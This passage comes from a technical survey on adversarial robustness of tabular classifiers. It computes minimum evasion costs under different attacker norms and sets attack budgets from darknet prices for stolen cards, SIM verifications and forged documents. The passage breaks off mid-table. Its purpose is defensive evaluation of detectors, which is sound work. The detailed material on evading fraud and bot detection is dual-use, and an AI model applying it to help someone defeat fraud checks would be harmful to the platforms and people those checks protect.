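A classifier can have a different weak point for each attacker. For example, suppose a linear detector with four features flags an input because its score is too high, and the attacker must lower the score by at least 3 to evade detection.

| Feature | Score reduction per unit | Largest change | Largest reduction | Rule for the interval-rule attacker |
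|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Up to 0.5, at cost 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | Up to 1, at cost 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | Up to 1 per use, at cost 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Up to 2 per use, at cost 2 |

The limits on each feature apply to every attacker, but the costs in the last column apply only to the interval-rule attacker. For the L1 attacker, each unit of change in any feature has a cost of 1.

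### The cheapest attack under each measure

The L0 attacker wants to change as few features as possible. A, B and C can each lower the score by at most 2, so none of them is enough alone. Moving D by 6 is enough, since it lowers the score by 6 × 0.5 = 3.

The L1 attacker wants the largest reduction per unit of change. A gives 4 points per unit, so the attacker moves it to its limit of 0.5, for a reduction of 2 points. B is the next best, and moving it by 0.5 gives the remaining point. The total change is 1.

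For the L-infinity attacker, only the largest change counts, so moving more features by the same distance costs nothing extra. If all four move by t, the score falls by

4t + 2t + t + 0.5t = 7.5t,

which reaches 3 at t = 0.4. This is within every feature's limit.

The interval-rule attacker compares the cost per point of reduction, which at full use is 2.5 for A, 1 for B and C, and 2 for D. Three points therefore cost at least 3, and the attacker can get them for exactly 3 by moving B and C by 1 unit each. Moving C by 3 units would cost the same, but C can move only 2.

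| Attack | L0 | L1 | L-infinity | Rule cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D by 6 | **1** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A by 0.5, B by 0.5 | 2 | **1** | 0.5 | 7 |
| All four by 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | **0.4** | 10 |
| B by 1, C by 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **3** |

Each attack is the cheapest only under its own measure. The L0 attacker's choice costs 15 times the minimum under L-infinity, and the L1 attacker's choice costs more than twice the minimum under the interval rules.

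### What makes a feature attractive

The L0 attacker judges a feature by its effect over its whole range. D has the weakest effect per unit but by far the widest range. The L1 attacker judges a feature by its effect per unit of cost, so A is the best choice and D is the worst.

This contrast depends on the units. If an analyst divides each feature by its largest possible change, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1, the reductions per unit become 2, 2, 2 and 5. The cheapest L1 attack is now to change D by 0.6 of its range. This is the same attack the L0 attacker chooses, although the detector and the possible changes have stayed the same.

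The interval-rule attacker looks for a low cost per use and for uses that achieve the required reduction without excess. If evasion needed a reduction of 3.1, the attacker would need a second use of C, and the cost would rise from 3 to 4. The L1 cost would rise only from 1 to 1.05, and the L0 cost would stay at 1.

A defender who can make one feature unchangeable, for instance by checking it against an independent source, would choose which feature to protect based on the assumed attacker. The table gives the minimum evasion cost after the defender protects one feature.

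| Protected feature | L0 | L1 | L-infinity | Rule cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 3 |

Protecting A doubles the L1 cost but doesn't affect the interval-rule attacker, who already avoids A because changing it costs too much. Only protecting D helps against the L0 attacker, and it doesn't change the L1 or interval-rule cost.

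### A formula for linear classifiers

If features have no range limits, the minimum cost for a linear classifier follows from its weights. Let m be the required reduction and w_i the weight of feature i. An attacker who moves every feature in the helpful direction lowers the score by

Σ |w_i| · |delta_i|.

Replacing every weight in this sum with the largest weight can only increase it, so

Σ |w_i| · |delta_i| ≤ max |w_i| · Σ |delta_i|.

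The left side has to reach m, so the L1 distance must be at least m / max |w_i|. The attacker achieves this minimum by moving only the feature with the largest weight. In the example, that means moving A by 3 / 4 = 0.75.

For L-infinity, the same step works with the changes instead of the weights:

Σ |w_i| · |delta_i| ≤ max |delta_i| · Σ |w_i|.

The minimum L-infinity distance is therefore m / Σ |w_i|, or 3 / 7.5 = 0.4, and the attacker achieves it by moving every feature equally far.

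| Attacker | Minimum distance | How the attacker achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | m / max \|w_i\| | Moves the feature with the largest weight |
| L2 | m / √(Σ w_i²) | Moves each feature in proportion to its weight |
| L-infinity | m / Σ \|w_i\| | Moves every feature by the same amount |

The norm in each denominator is the dual of the attacker's norm. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. If changing feature i costs the L1 attacker p_i per unit, |w_i| / p_i replaces |w_i|, so the best feature to change is the one with the most effect per unit of cost.

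Under these formulas, adding features of equal weight reduces the L-infinity distance but not the L1 distance. For a detector with 100 features of weight 1 and a required reduction of 3, the L1 distance is 3, as it would be with a single feature. The L-infinity distance is only 0.03, because 100 changes of 0.03 add up to 3.

Range limits can raise these minimums. If feature A can move by only 0.5, it yields 2 of the 3 points, and the L1 attacker has to get the last point from B, which yields half as much per unit of change. This raises the L1 cost from 0.75 to 1. The L-infinity cost stays at 0.4 because no feature reaches its limit.

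### How far an L1 attack can spread

Tighter limits push the L1 attacker towards the L-infinity attack. Suppose one common cap replaces the four separate limits in the example:

| Cap on every feature | Cheapest L1 attack (A, B, C, D) | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.3, 0) | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 |

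Below 0.4, evasion is impossible at any L1 budget.

*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks on image classifiers with a fixed L1 budget and a cap on how much each colour value could change. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset with ordinary training, a cap of at most an eighth of the full range preserved at least 95 percent of the original success rate. At the chosen caps, the largest change fell by a median of 80 percent and the attacks spread over nearly three times as many values. An L1 budget favours concentrated attacks, but an attacker with budget to spare may not need them. A table with 20 columns may leave much less room to spread a change than an image with thousands of values.

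The attack has to apply the cap during the search. If an analyst clips the changes to A and B from 0.5 to 0.4 after the search, the reduction falls from 3 to 2.4 and the evasion fails. A search that applies the cap can make up the loss by changing C and D if the budget allows. In the image tests, this kind of search kept up to 88 percentage points more of the attack success than clipping did.

The search algorithm also affects how many features an attack changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two algorithms on image classifiers, one using the L1 norm and the other using the nearly identical L1.01 norm. The L1 attacks changed more values on most models, even though they appeared more concentrated by another measure.

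Trimming a finished attack can miss a sparser one that a direct search would find. For their tabular attacks, He and colleagues tried to undo or shrink the changes one at a time while keeping the evasion successful. They reduced the number of changed features for only one combination of dataset and model, and inferred that most of the changes were essential. But in the linear example, undoing any one of the four changes of 0.4 also breaks the evasion, even though changing D alone by a larger amount is enough.

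### When the score moves in steps

The linear formulas don't apply to tree ensembles, because changing a feature has no effect until it crosses a threshold. Suppose the detector consists of four stumps, and each feature lowers the score only when it reaches its limit: A by 2 points at 0.5, B by 2 at 1, C by 2 at 2 and D by 5 at 10.

The L0 attacker still uses D, but must now move it by 10. The L1 attacker moves A by 0.5 and B by 1, for a total cost of 1.5. The cheapest L-infinity attack now makes the same two changes, at a cost of 1, and also moving C and D partway would not lower that cost. The interval-rule attacker moves B by 1 and C by 2, at a cost of 4.

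The attackers still differ in whether one change leaves less budget for another. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* shows this for ensembles whose thresholds are far enough apart that the attacker can deal with each tree independently. An L-infinity attacker can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, but an L0 or L1 attacker has to divide one budget among the trees.

### Which models are easiest to evade

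In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues trained and compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would evade each model under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. They found the exact minimum for five models with an integer program. For a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, they used heuristic searches, which can overestimate the minimum.

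Boosted trees and a random forest were the easiest to evade under all four norms, although they misclassified only 0.25 and 0.20 percent of the test images, compared with 1.5 percent for the linear models. The support vector machine seemed the hardest to evade. The comparison between the trees and the linear models is reliable because the smallest changes needed to evade them were computed exactly, but the difference between the trees and the neural network or support vector machine may be smaller than it looks.

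Kantchelian and colleagues also found that a linear model trained with L1 regularization was easier to evade than one trained with L2 regularization. L1 regularization, which is separate from the L1 attacker, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights during training. It tends to set many weights to zero and leave large weights on a few pixels, so a small change to one of those pixels can change the score a lot.

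Concentrated weights can explain why one detector is easier to evade than another under L1 and L2, but not under L-infinity, because the distance to evasion depends on the dual norm of the weights. Take two detectors that both need a reduction of 3, one with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1). Their L1 distances are 0.75 and 3, and their L2 distances are 0.75 and 1.5. Their L-infinity distances are both 0.75 because the weights have the same sum. Any difference under L-infinity must come from the size of the required reduction or the total weight.

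In another test, Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on attacks that changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels. The resulting model appeared harder to evade under L0 than any of the original seven, but it was easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The search for the smallest evasions of this model was incomplete, so the L0 gain may be overstated. The losses under the other three norms are real because they come from evasions the search found.

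A smaller version of this problem appears in loan data. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) trained a default classifier on examples from DeepFool, an attack that minimizes the L2 distance. The training raised the classifier's ROC AUC against DeepFool from 0.872 to 0.908. Its ROC AUC against salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen features to extreme values, barely changed, from 0.865 to 0.864. This noise is closer to an L0 attack, but it doesn't search for the worst change.

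Trees don't always rank low. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method to network traffic, with an L-infinity attacker who could change 42 of 82 features. At the largest limit, which allowed roughly a fivefold change in a typical feature, a random forest provably detected at least 98.8 percent of the malicious traffic, and XGBoost at least 99.3 percent. Two neural networks detected only 18.7 and 66.7 percent under the strongest attack tried. Zaro suspects that the trees rely on features the attacker cannot change, but did not check this. On the digits, the attacker could change every pixel.

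Tree ensembles also differ from one another in robustness. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a random forest scored 0.769 on a robustness measure against a black-box attack on phishing data, while XGBoost scored 0.372. Training XGBoost on attacked rows raised its score to 0.755.

### The same tabular models under two norms

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, using 11 tabular datasets. Three were L-infinity attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD), which maximize the error within a fixed limit, and two were L2 attacks (DeepFool and C&W), which look for a small change that succeeds. Numeric features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the comparisons below use an L-infinity limit of 0.3.

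| Measure | L-infinity attacks | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed, numeric datasets | About 80–100% | Typically 17–80% | Usually 50–74%, but 5–28% on the 50-feature dataset |
| L2 distance, Adult census data | Mostly 0.64–1.96, up to 4.42 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.00–0.13 |
| L2 distance, electricity data, logistic regression | About 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Altered rows that are outliers, Adult census data | Near 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |

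The L-infinity attacks changed nearly every feature, as the linear example suggests. The L2 attacks changed fewer, even though in the linear formula the smallest L2 change that evades the classifier moves every feature with a nonzero weight. Failed attacks and changes too small to count may partly explain the lower shares of changed features.

The distances are harder to interpret. Nothing made the L-infinity attacks stop early, so their distances are not the smallest that would evade the models. Some of C&W's near-zero distances come from failed attacks. For example, it changed no features against logistic regression on the phoneme data. The electricity data give a fairer comparison because C&W succeeded on nearly every row, but DeepFool's shorter average distance suggests that C&W often missed the minimum.

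Some of the reported distances also conflict with the stated limit. The phoneme data have five features, so an attack that changes each by at most 0.3 can move a point by an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67. The benchmark reports 1.27 for PGD and 1.05 for FGSM. Either those runs used a larger limit or the distances are on another scale, so the figures are better evidence for the broad contrast between the two groups than for any exact ratio.

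TabAttackBench has no L0, L1 or interval-rule attacker, so it doesn't test the full contrast in the four-feature example. An attacker can also change fewer features without switching to another norm. In tests of CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues started with an L-infinity attack and added a step that minimizes the number of changed features, which cut that number by up to half.

The norm may matter less than the changes the threat model permits. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network for loan data, keeping the L-infinity limit at 0.1 and varying the constraints. When they ignored the constraints during the attack and discarded impossible rows afterwards, an average of 3.7 feasible evasions remained. When the attack enforced the constraints and changed only features under the applicant's control, it found 2,832.3. On a dataset of online payments, enforcing the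 constraints also increased the number of feasible evasions, but restricting the attacker to controllable features reduced it again.

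## Setting the budget

A modeler can base the budget on what the attacker would have to pay or on what they would earn from a successful attack. If neither gives a firm number, the modeler can report results for many budgets.

### Prices from the market

Kireev and colleagues took some of their prices from darknet markets and assumed the rest.

| Classifier | Change | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
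| Twitter bots | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 | Estimated from darknet prices of accounts |
| Twitter bots | Tweets or replies by the account | $2 | Estimated from darknet prices of accounts |
| Payment fraud | Different card | $20 | Darknet price |
| Payment fraud | Different device | $0.10 | Assumed, since software can fake it |
| Payment fraud | Different email domain | $0.20 | Assumed, since registering an address takes more effort |
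| Home loans | Different phone number | $10 | Darknet price of a SIM card |
| Home loans | Temporary change to official records, such as taking over a car's ownership | $100 | Assumed |
| Home loans | Forged document, such as a university diploma | $1,000 | Assumed |

Their list has no price for account age, although they treat it as changeable.

A defender can now check some of these prices against an index that continuously tracks what fake-account verifications cost on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge announced the index in December 2025 in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Most platforms text a one-time code to a phone number before they accept a new account, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the *Science* article behind the index. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number to receive the code. The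 table gives average prices per verification for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Price | Platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Shopify | $0.08 |

The relevant price depends on whether other users can see where an account was registered. Someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it in another, so a defender in Japan should not assume that the attacker pays the Japanese price. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, which pushes attackers to buy local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no such link to elections.

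List prices can understate the cost of a working account. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. If both charged $0.26 per attempt, successful or not, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and less than $0.29 from the second.

Reuse has the opposite effect. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Similarly, if a stolen payment card bought for $20 works for ten payments before the bank blocks it, it adds only $2 to the cost of each payment. A budget of $10 per payment would then cover a new card, although it doesn't in the fraud experiment.

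Prices also need a date because offers can change. Vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications in September 2025, after Russia banned third-party account registrations, so the $0.08 price in the table may no longer be available. A verification only opens a new account. An operator who needs an account with a long history has to buy something else, and the index doesn't include its price.

### Why a lower bound on costs is enough

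A defender rarely knows exactly what an attacker pays, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough. As with the relaxed cost in training, if no estimate is above the real cost, the perturbation set built from the estimates contains every attack the real attacker can afford, so robustness on that set is sufficient. For example, pricing a $20 card at $15 excludes no real attack, but pricing it at $30 wrongly excludes a purchase by an attacker with $25.

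A defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget should overestimate it rather than risk underestimating it.

Setting price estimates too low reduces accuracy. If the defender priced the card at $5, all three changes in the fraud experiment would cost $5.30, and an attacker with $10 could make them all. This attacker would be in the same position as the real $30 attacker, against whom hiding the three features worked better than training with them. The estimate should therefore be the lowest price the defender has some evidence for, which is usually higher than the lowest price imaginable.

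### What real attackers do

Past attacks can also inform the budget. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that there is abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. Their supplementary material includes screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages and data from a 2021 anti-phishing contest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who computes gradients to craft real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor queries.

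This evidence is about how attackers search, and it doesn't justify a smaller budget. An attacker who guesses may spend much more than the minimum evasion cost. Suppose a bot operator pays €31 for an older account, more followers and a different device, when the €6 spent on account age would have been enough. The operator's budget was at least €31. Records of clumsy attacks can therefore establish a minimum budget but not a maximum. They are also incomplete, because a defender mostly learns about evasions that someone eventually noticed.

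### What a successful attack earns

A fraudster has more reason to spend $30 on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $20 one. Kireev and colleagues represent this with the utility of an attack, which is its gain minus its cost:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ, the required profit. If the gain g(x) stays the same whichever disguise the attacker chooses, this condition becomes

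g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ, or c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

The right-hand side gives each input its own budget. For a gain of $200 and a required profit of $50, the budget is $150. If the gain is below the required profit, the budget is zero. The table applies the fraud prices to three payments, with a required profit of $50.

| Payment | Budget | Changes the fraudster can afford |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | None |
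| $60 | $10 | Device and email domain |
| $200 | $150 | Device, email domain and card |

All three changes together cost $20.30, so the fraudster can afford them on any payment of at least $70.30. The exact budget matters only for payments between $50 and $70.30, because the fraudster doesn't attack smaller payments and can make all three changes on larger ones.

A fixed budget can allow attacks that lose money. On the Twitter data, Kireev and colleagues' main attack succeeded on 80.2 percent of correctly classified accounts with a budget of $1,000, but on only 21.6 percent when the attacker had to at least break even. On the fraud data, the break-even attacker succeeded on 56.2 percent, almost the same rate as with a fixed budget of $30. The Twitter result depends on how much a bot is worth to its operator. Kireev and colleagues used the number of followers as the gain, which in effect values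 each follower at $1. At one cent per follower, the break-even budgets would be a hundred times smaller.

The gain can also account for the risk of getting caught. If a fraudster has a 10 percent chance of being caught later and losing $200, the expected loss is $20, and the budget for the $200 payment falls from $150 to $130. The attacker's cash also limits the budget, so a fraudster with only $30 has a budget of $30 for that payment.

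When the attacker can change the gain, the formula can count the same loss twice. Suppose a fraudster cuts a $200 payment to $150 and buys a $20 card. The profit is $130, which the modeler can calculate as a gain of $150 minus the $20 card, or as the original $200 minus a cost of $70 ($50 for the cut and $20 for the card). Lowering the gain to $150 and also charging $50 for the cut would subtract the $50 twice and give $80.

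Kireev and colleagues let the fraudster change the payment amount, so that the gain from an attack could vary. Attacks on undefended models gave similar results. Models trained against attackers who require a certain profit still resisted attack better than undefended ones, but training for a smaller required profit no longer reliably made them more robust. The researchers suggest that this is because the training had assumed a fixed gain.

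### Training for the wrong budget

Kireev and colleagues also measured how neural networks perform when the defender trains for the wrong kind of attacker. They trained some networks with cost-bounded training, which gives the attacker the same budget on every input, and others with utility-bounded training, which sets each input's budget from the gain and a required profit. They then tested each network against both kinds of attacker.

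They compared the results with those of an undefended classifier and of one that sets every changeable feature to zero during training and use. A defense is useful only if it is more robust than the undefended classifier and more accurate than the one without the changeable features.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with changeable features masked | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
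| IEEECIS (payment fraud) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (home loans) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Masking almost solves the Twitter problem and lowers performance by 0.2 percentage points, so no other defenses were tested there. On HomeCredit, masking removes 28 of 33 features and leaves a classifier only slightly better than guessing.

When the attacker also had a fixed budget, cost-bounded training worked well up to the budget it assumed, but larger budgets made attacks profitable again. In an example from Kireev and colleagues, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 makes a high profit against a defender who trained for a budget of 10. This example must refer to HomeCredit, because the fraud attacks stop at $30. On HomeCredit, $10 pays for one new phone number, while $1,000 pays for a forged document or ten temporary changes to official records.

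Against a profit-seeking attacker, cost-bounded training helped on the fraud data, although masking worked better at a budget of $30. On HomeCredit, cost-bounded training barely improved on the ordinary classifier against this attacker, and one model trained with a $4,000 budget raised the attacker's utility.

The prices may explain why a fixed budget did so little on HomeCredit. Making every change on the price list once, except those to income and credit scores, costs $4,340.50. The gain is the full loan amount, and successful fixed-budget attacks on undefended models earned an average of $400,000 to $600,000. An applicant who wants $600,000 and requires a profit of $300,000 has a budget of $300,000, which is 30 times the largest budget in the paper's list of cost-bounded models.

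The increase in utility is harder to interpret because the paper reports the average utility of successful attacks. Suppose three attacks earn $100,000, $100,000 and $700,000, an average of $300,000. If a defense stops the two smaller ones, the average rises to $700,000, even though the total loss falls from $900,000 to $700,000. A defender who cares about money should also look at the total. The $4,000 model is missing from the paper's list of training budgets, which makes the result difficult to check.

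Utility-bounded training did better against profit-seeking attackers. On the fraud data, these attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. On HomeCredit, models trained with required profits below $500,000 were only partly protected, but training with a required profit of $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40 percent without affecting accuracy. Accuracy probably did not suffer because every loan below $1 million then has a budget of zero during training, so the algorithm alters only the largest loans.

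Utility-bounded training also made both classifiers more robust against attackers with a fixed budget, though neither kind of training was consistently better against these attackers. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend it when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. That advice is reasonable if the defender can estimate the attacker's gains. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses depend on correct estimates of the attacker's objective, costs, budget and gains, and that the effect of errors in them needs more study.

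### One budget for many inputs

An attacker may also have a fixed sum to spend across many inputs. Justin and colleagues use a shared budget of this kind in their classification trees. With i for the row and f for the feature, their condition is

Σ_i Σ_f γ_if · |delta_if| ≤ K,

where γ_if is the cost of changing feature f in row i by one unit.

Finding the worst attack on a given tree takes two steps. The first is to calculate each row's minimum evasion cost by finding the smallest changes that would send the row down each path ending in a wrong prediction, then keeping the lowest-cost option. The second is to sort the rows by this cost and alter them in order, lowest first, until the budget runs out. Rows that the tree already misclassifies have a cost of zero.

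Take five correctly classified rows and a budget of 7:

| Row | Minimum evasion cost | Shared budget of 7 | Budget of 7 for each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Evades | Evades |
| B | 2 | Evades | Evades |
| C | 3 | Evades | Evades |
| D | 5 | Detected | Evades |
| E | 8 | Detected | Detected |
| Total spent | | 6 | 11 |

With a shared budget, the attacker spends 6 on A, B and C, and the remaining 1 is not enough for D. No other choice evades on more rows, because any four rows cost at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11.

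Starting with the cheapest rows is best only if every evasion has the same value. If D earned €500 and the others €10 each, the attacker would choose D first and then A or B, for a total of €510, compared with €30 from the three cheapest rows. When gains differ, the modeler has to solve a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a limit.

Justin and colleagues set the costs and the budget from probabilities because they study data that shift between training and use. Changing a value by one unit costs log(1 / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the probability that the value stays the same. The budget for a table with N rows is N · log(1 / λ), where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, λ = 0.85 and 100 rows, each unit of change costs 2.30 and the budget is 16.3, enough for seven such changes in the whole table.

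In their experiments, values of λ from about 0.75 to 0.9 worked best, though they lowered accuracy by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points when the data did not shift. At λ = 0.5, the largest budget tested, the median tree contained no tests and so gave every row the same prediction. Setting the budget far too high risks producing a similar classifier, which resists attack because its predictions don't depend on its input.

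Their method of choosing costs doesn't work for an attacker, who makes changes on purpose, because a rare change may be very cheap to make. A shared budget suits an attacker with limited cash and little time, such as a group with €1,000 to spend before a sale ends. If the attacks make money quickly, the group can reinvest it, so separate budgets based on the gain from each input are more realistic.

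### Reporting a curve over many budgets

Prices and gains often leave a wide range of plausible budgets. A security evaluation curve shows a classifier's performance at each of them. Biggio and colleagues proposed testing classifiers against attackers with increasing knowledge and ability to change the data, so that designers could make a better-informed choice between models. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers. The first is more accurate without an attack, but a designer might prefer the second because it loses less accuracy as the attack gets stronger.

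The next table gives invented detection rates for two fraud detectors, using the fraud prices from Kireev and colleagues.

| Budget | Changes the fraudster can afford | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | 96% | 90% |
| $0.10 | Device | 70% | 85% |
| $0.30 | Device and email domain | 50% | 82% |
| $20.30 | Device, email domain and card | 45% | 30% |

Q is better once the fraudster can fake a device, but P is better if the fraudster can make all three changes. The defender therefore only needs to know whether fraudsters will pay for another card, not their exact budget. Evidence on reuse or on the size of their payments can help answer that.

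The budgets in such a table should match the points where new changes become affordable. With these prices, the detection rate can fall only at $0.10, $0.20, $0.30, $20, $20.10, $20.20 and $20.30. A curve measured at $1, $3, $10 and $30 would miss most of these steps. If the attacker requires a certain profit, the horizontal axis can show that profit instead, and the budgets grow as it falls.

A curve also makes some errors visible. In the fraud experiment, $20.30 covers every permitted change, so a larger budget cannot help the attacker. Yet Kireev and colleagues report a success rate of 56.6 percent with $30 and 68.2 percent with an unlimited budget. Two broader searches with an unlimited budget gave 56.0 and 56.5 percent, so the 68.2 percent figure is probably a mistake.

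When comparing detectors, an analyst should also hold the false positive rate constant, because a detector that flags everything cannot be evaded. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) fixes the rate at 1 percent for handwritten digits, spam and PDF malware, and plots the detection rate against the largest change the attacker can make. The detection rate of a more secure classifier should fall more gradually as that limit rises.

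An average evasion cost, such as the one behind the 10.6-fold increase in Chen and colleagues' Twitter experiment, cannot replace the curve. Four inputs with minimum evasion costs of 1, 1, 1 and 37 have the same average as four inputs with costs of 10 each, but an attacker with a budget of 5 can evade on three inputs in the first set and none in the second.

If every price is half its true value, the curve keeps its shape and the defender only has to double the budgets on the axis. An error in the card price alone shifts only the steps that involve the card. The defender can redraw the curve with the lowest and highest plausible card prices to see whether the choice between P and Q changes.

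## Finding the worst attack within the budget

Once the modeler has set the attack costs and a budget K, the analyst must check whether A(x) contains an evasion. This is harder with a total budget than with a box constraint.

Take a detector that adds up the scores of stumps on 25 features. Under a box constraint, the analyst can find the worst value of each feature within its interval separately and add up the 25 score reductions. A total budget rules this out, because changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. Even if the attacker can only change each feature fully or leave it alone, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million.

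### Which cases are easy

Wang and colleagues compare how hard it is to find the worst attack within the budget across classifiers and norms. In the table, T is the number of stumps and d is the number of features.

| Classifier | L-infinity | L0 | L1, L2 and other finite p above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Stump ensemble | Polynomial | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete |
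| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, although many instances that arise in practice are quick to solve.

The minimum evasion cost is easy to find for a single tree because each leaf corresponds to a box, with one interval per feature. For every leaf with the wrong class, the analyst moves each feature that lies outside the leaf's interval to the nearest edge. The lowest total cost over these leaves is the minimum evasion cost. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. The same method works for any cost that is a sum over features, including the cost of interval rules, if the analyst replaces the distance to each interval with the lowest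 cost of moving the feature into it.

For a stump ensemble and a plain L0 budget, the analyst only has to add up the k largest single-feature reductions, as with a linear score. Wang and colleagues ran this check on ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist L-infinity changes, and it took at most 0.012 seconds per row. With one feature changed, the diabetes model misclassified all of its test rows, and the breast cancer model misclassified 95.6 percent of its test rows.

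Finding an input that evades a tree ensemble is NP-hard even without a budget. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this with 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and −n if it doesn't, where n is the number of clauses. If every clause holds, the total score is n. If any clause fails, the total is at most −n + (n − 1) = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. The difficulty arises because different trees can require different values of the same features. A box constraint therefore lets the analyst treat features separately in a stump ensemble, but not in a general tree ensemble.

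### The knapsack problem in a stump ensemble

Wang and colleagues prove the hardness result for stumps by rewriting any knapsack problem as an evasion problem. Suppose item i has weight w_i and value v_i, and the question is whether some set of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature, with a threshold w_i^(1/p) away from the feature's current value. Crossing the threshold lowers the score by v_i. The score starts at D, and the attacker has an Lp budget of C^(1/p).

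If the attacker crosses the thresholds in a set S, the Lp distance is

(Σ w_i)^(1/p), with the sum over S.

This attack is within the budget exactly when the items in S weigh at most C, and it lowers the score to zero or below exactly when they are worth at least D. A fast exact method for stumps would therefore solve every knapsack problem. The printed proof is imprecise about values exactly on a threshold, but slightly shifting the thresholds and the starting score fixes this when the weights and values are whole numbers.

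The L0 attacker escapes this result only because every feature has the same price. If changing feature i costs alpha_i, the attacker either leaves it alone or takes its largest possible reduction, g_i, since the size of the change is free. With z_i = 1 for a changed feature and 0 otherwise, the attacker's problem is to

maximize Σ g_i z_i subject to Σ alpha_i z_i ≤ K.

This is the knapsack problem, with costs as weights and score reductions as values. Any knapsack problem can be written this way, with one stump per item, so the weighted L0 problem is NP-complete for stumps too. The same argument applies to interval rules, since a list of rules can allow each feature a single change at its own cost.

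### Where a greedy search fails

One shortcut is to start with the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the budget is 10, the attacker must lower the score by 9, and three changes are available.

| Change | Cost | Score reduction | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The greedy search picks A and has 4 left, which isn't enough for B or C. It stops after lowering the score by 7, and the evasion fails. Picking B and C instead costs exactly 10 and lowers the score by 10, which is enough to evade the detector.

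The greedy order works for an L1 attacker against a linear classifier because the attacker can use the last of its budget to move a feature partway. But moving a feature only partway to a stump's threshold doesn't change the stump's output.

Dynamic programming finds the best combination of changes without trying every combination. It processes the changes one at a time and records the largest reduction achievable within each possible budget.

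| Changes considered | Budget 0–4 | Budget 5 | Budget 6–9 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
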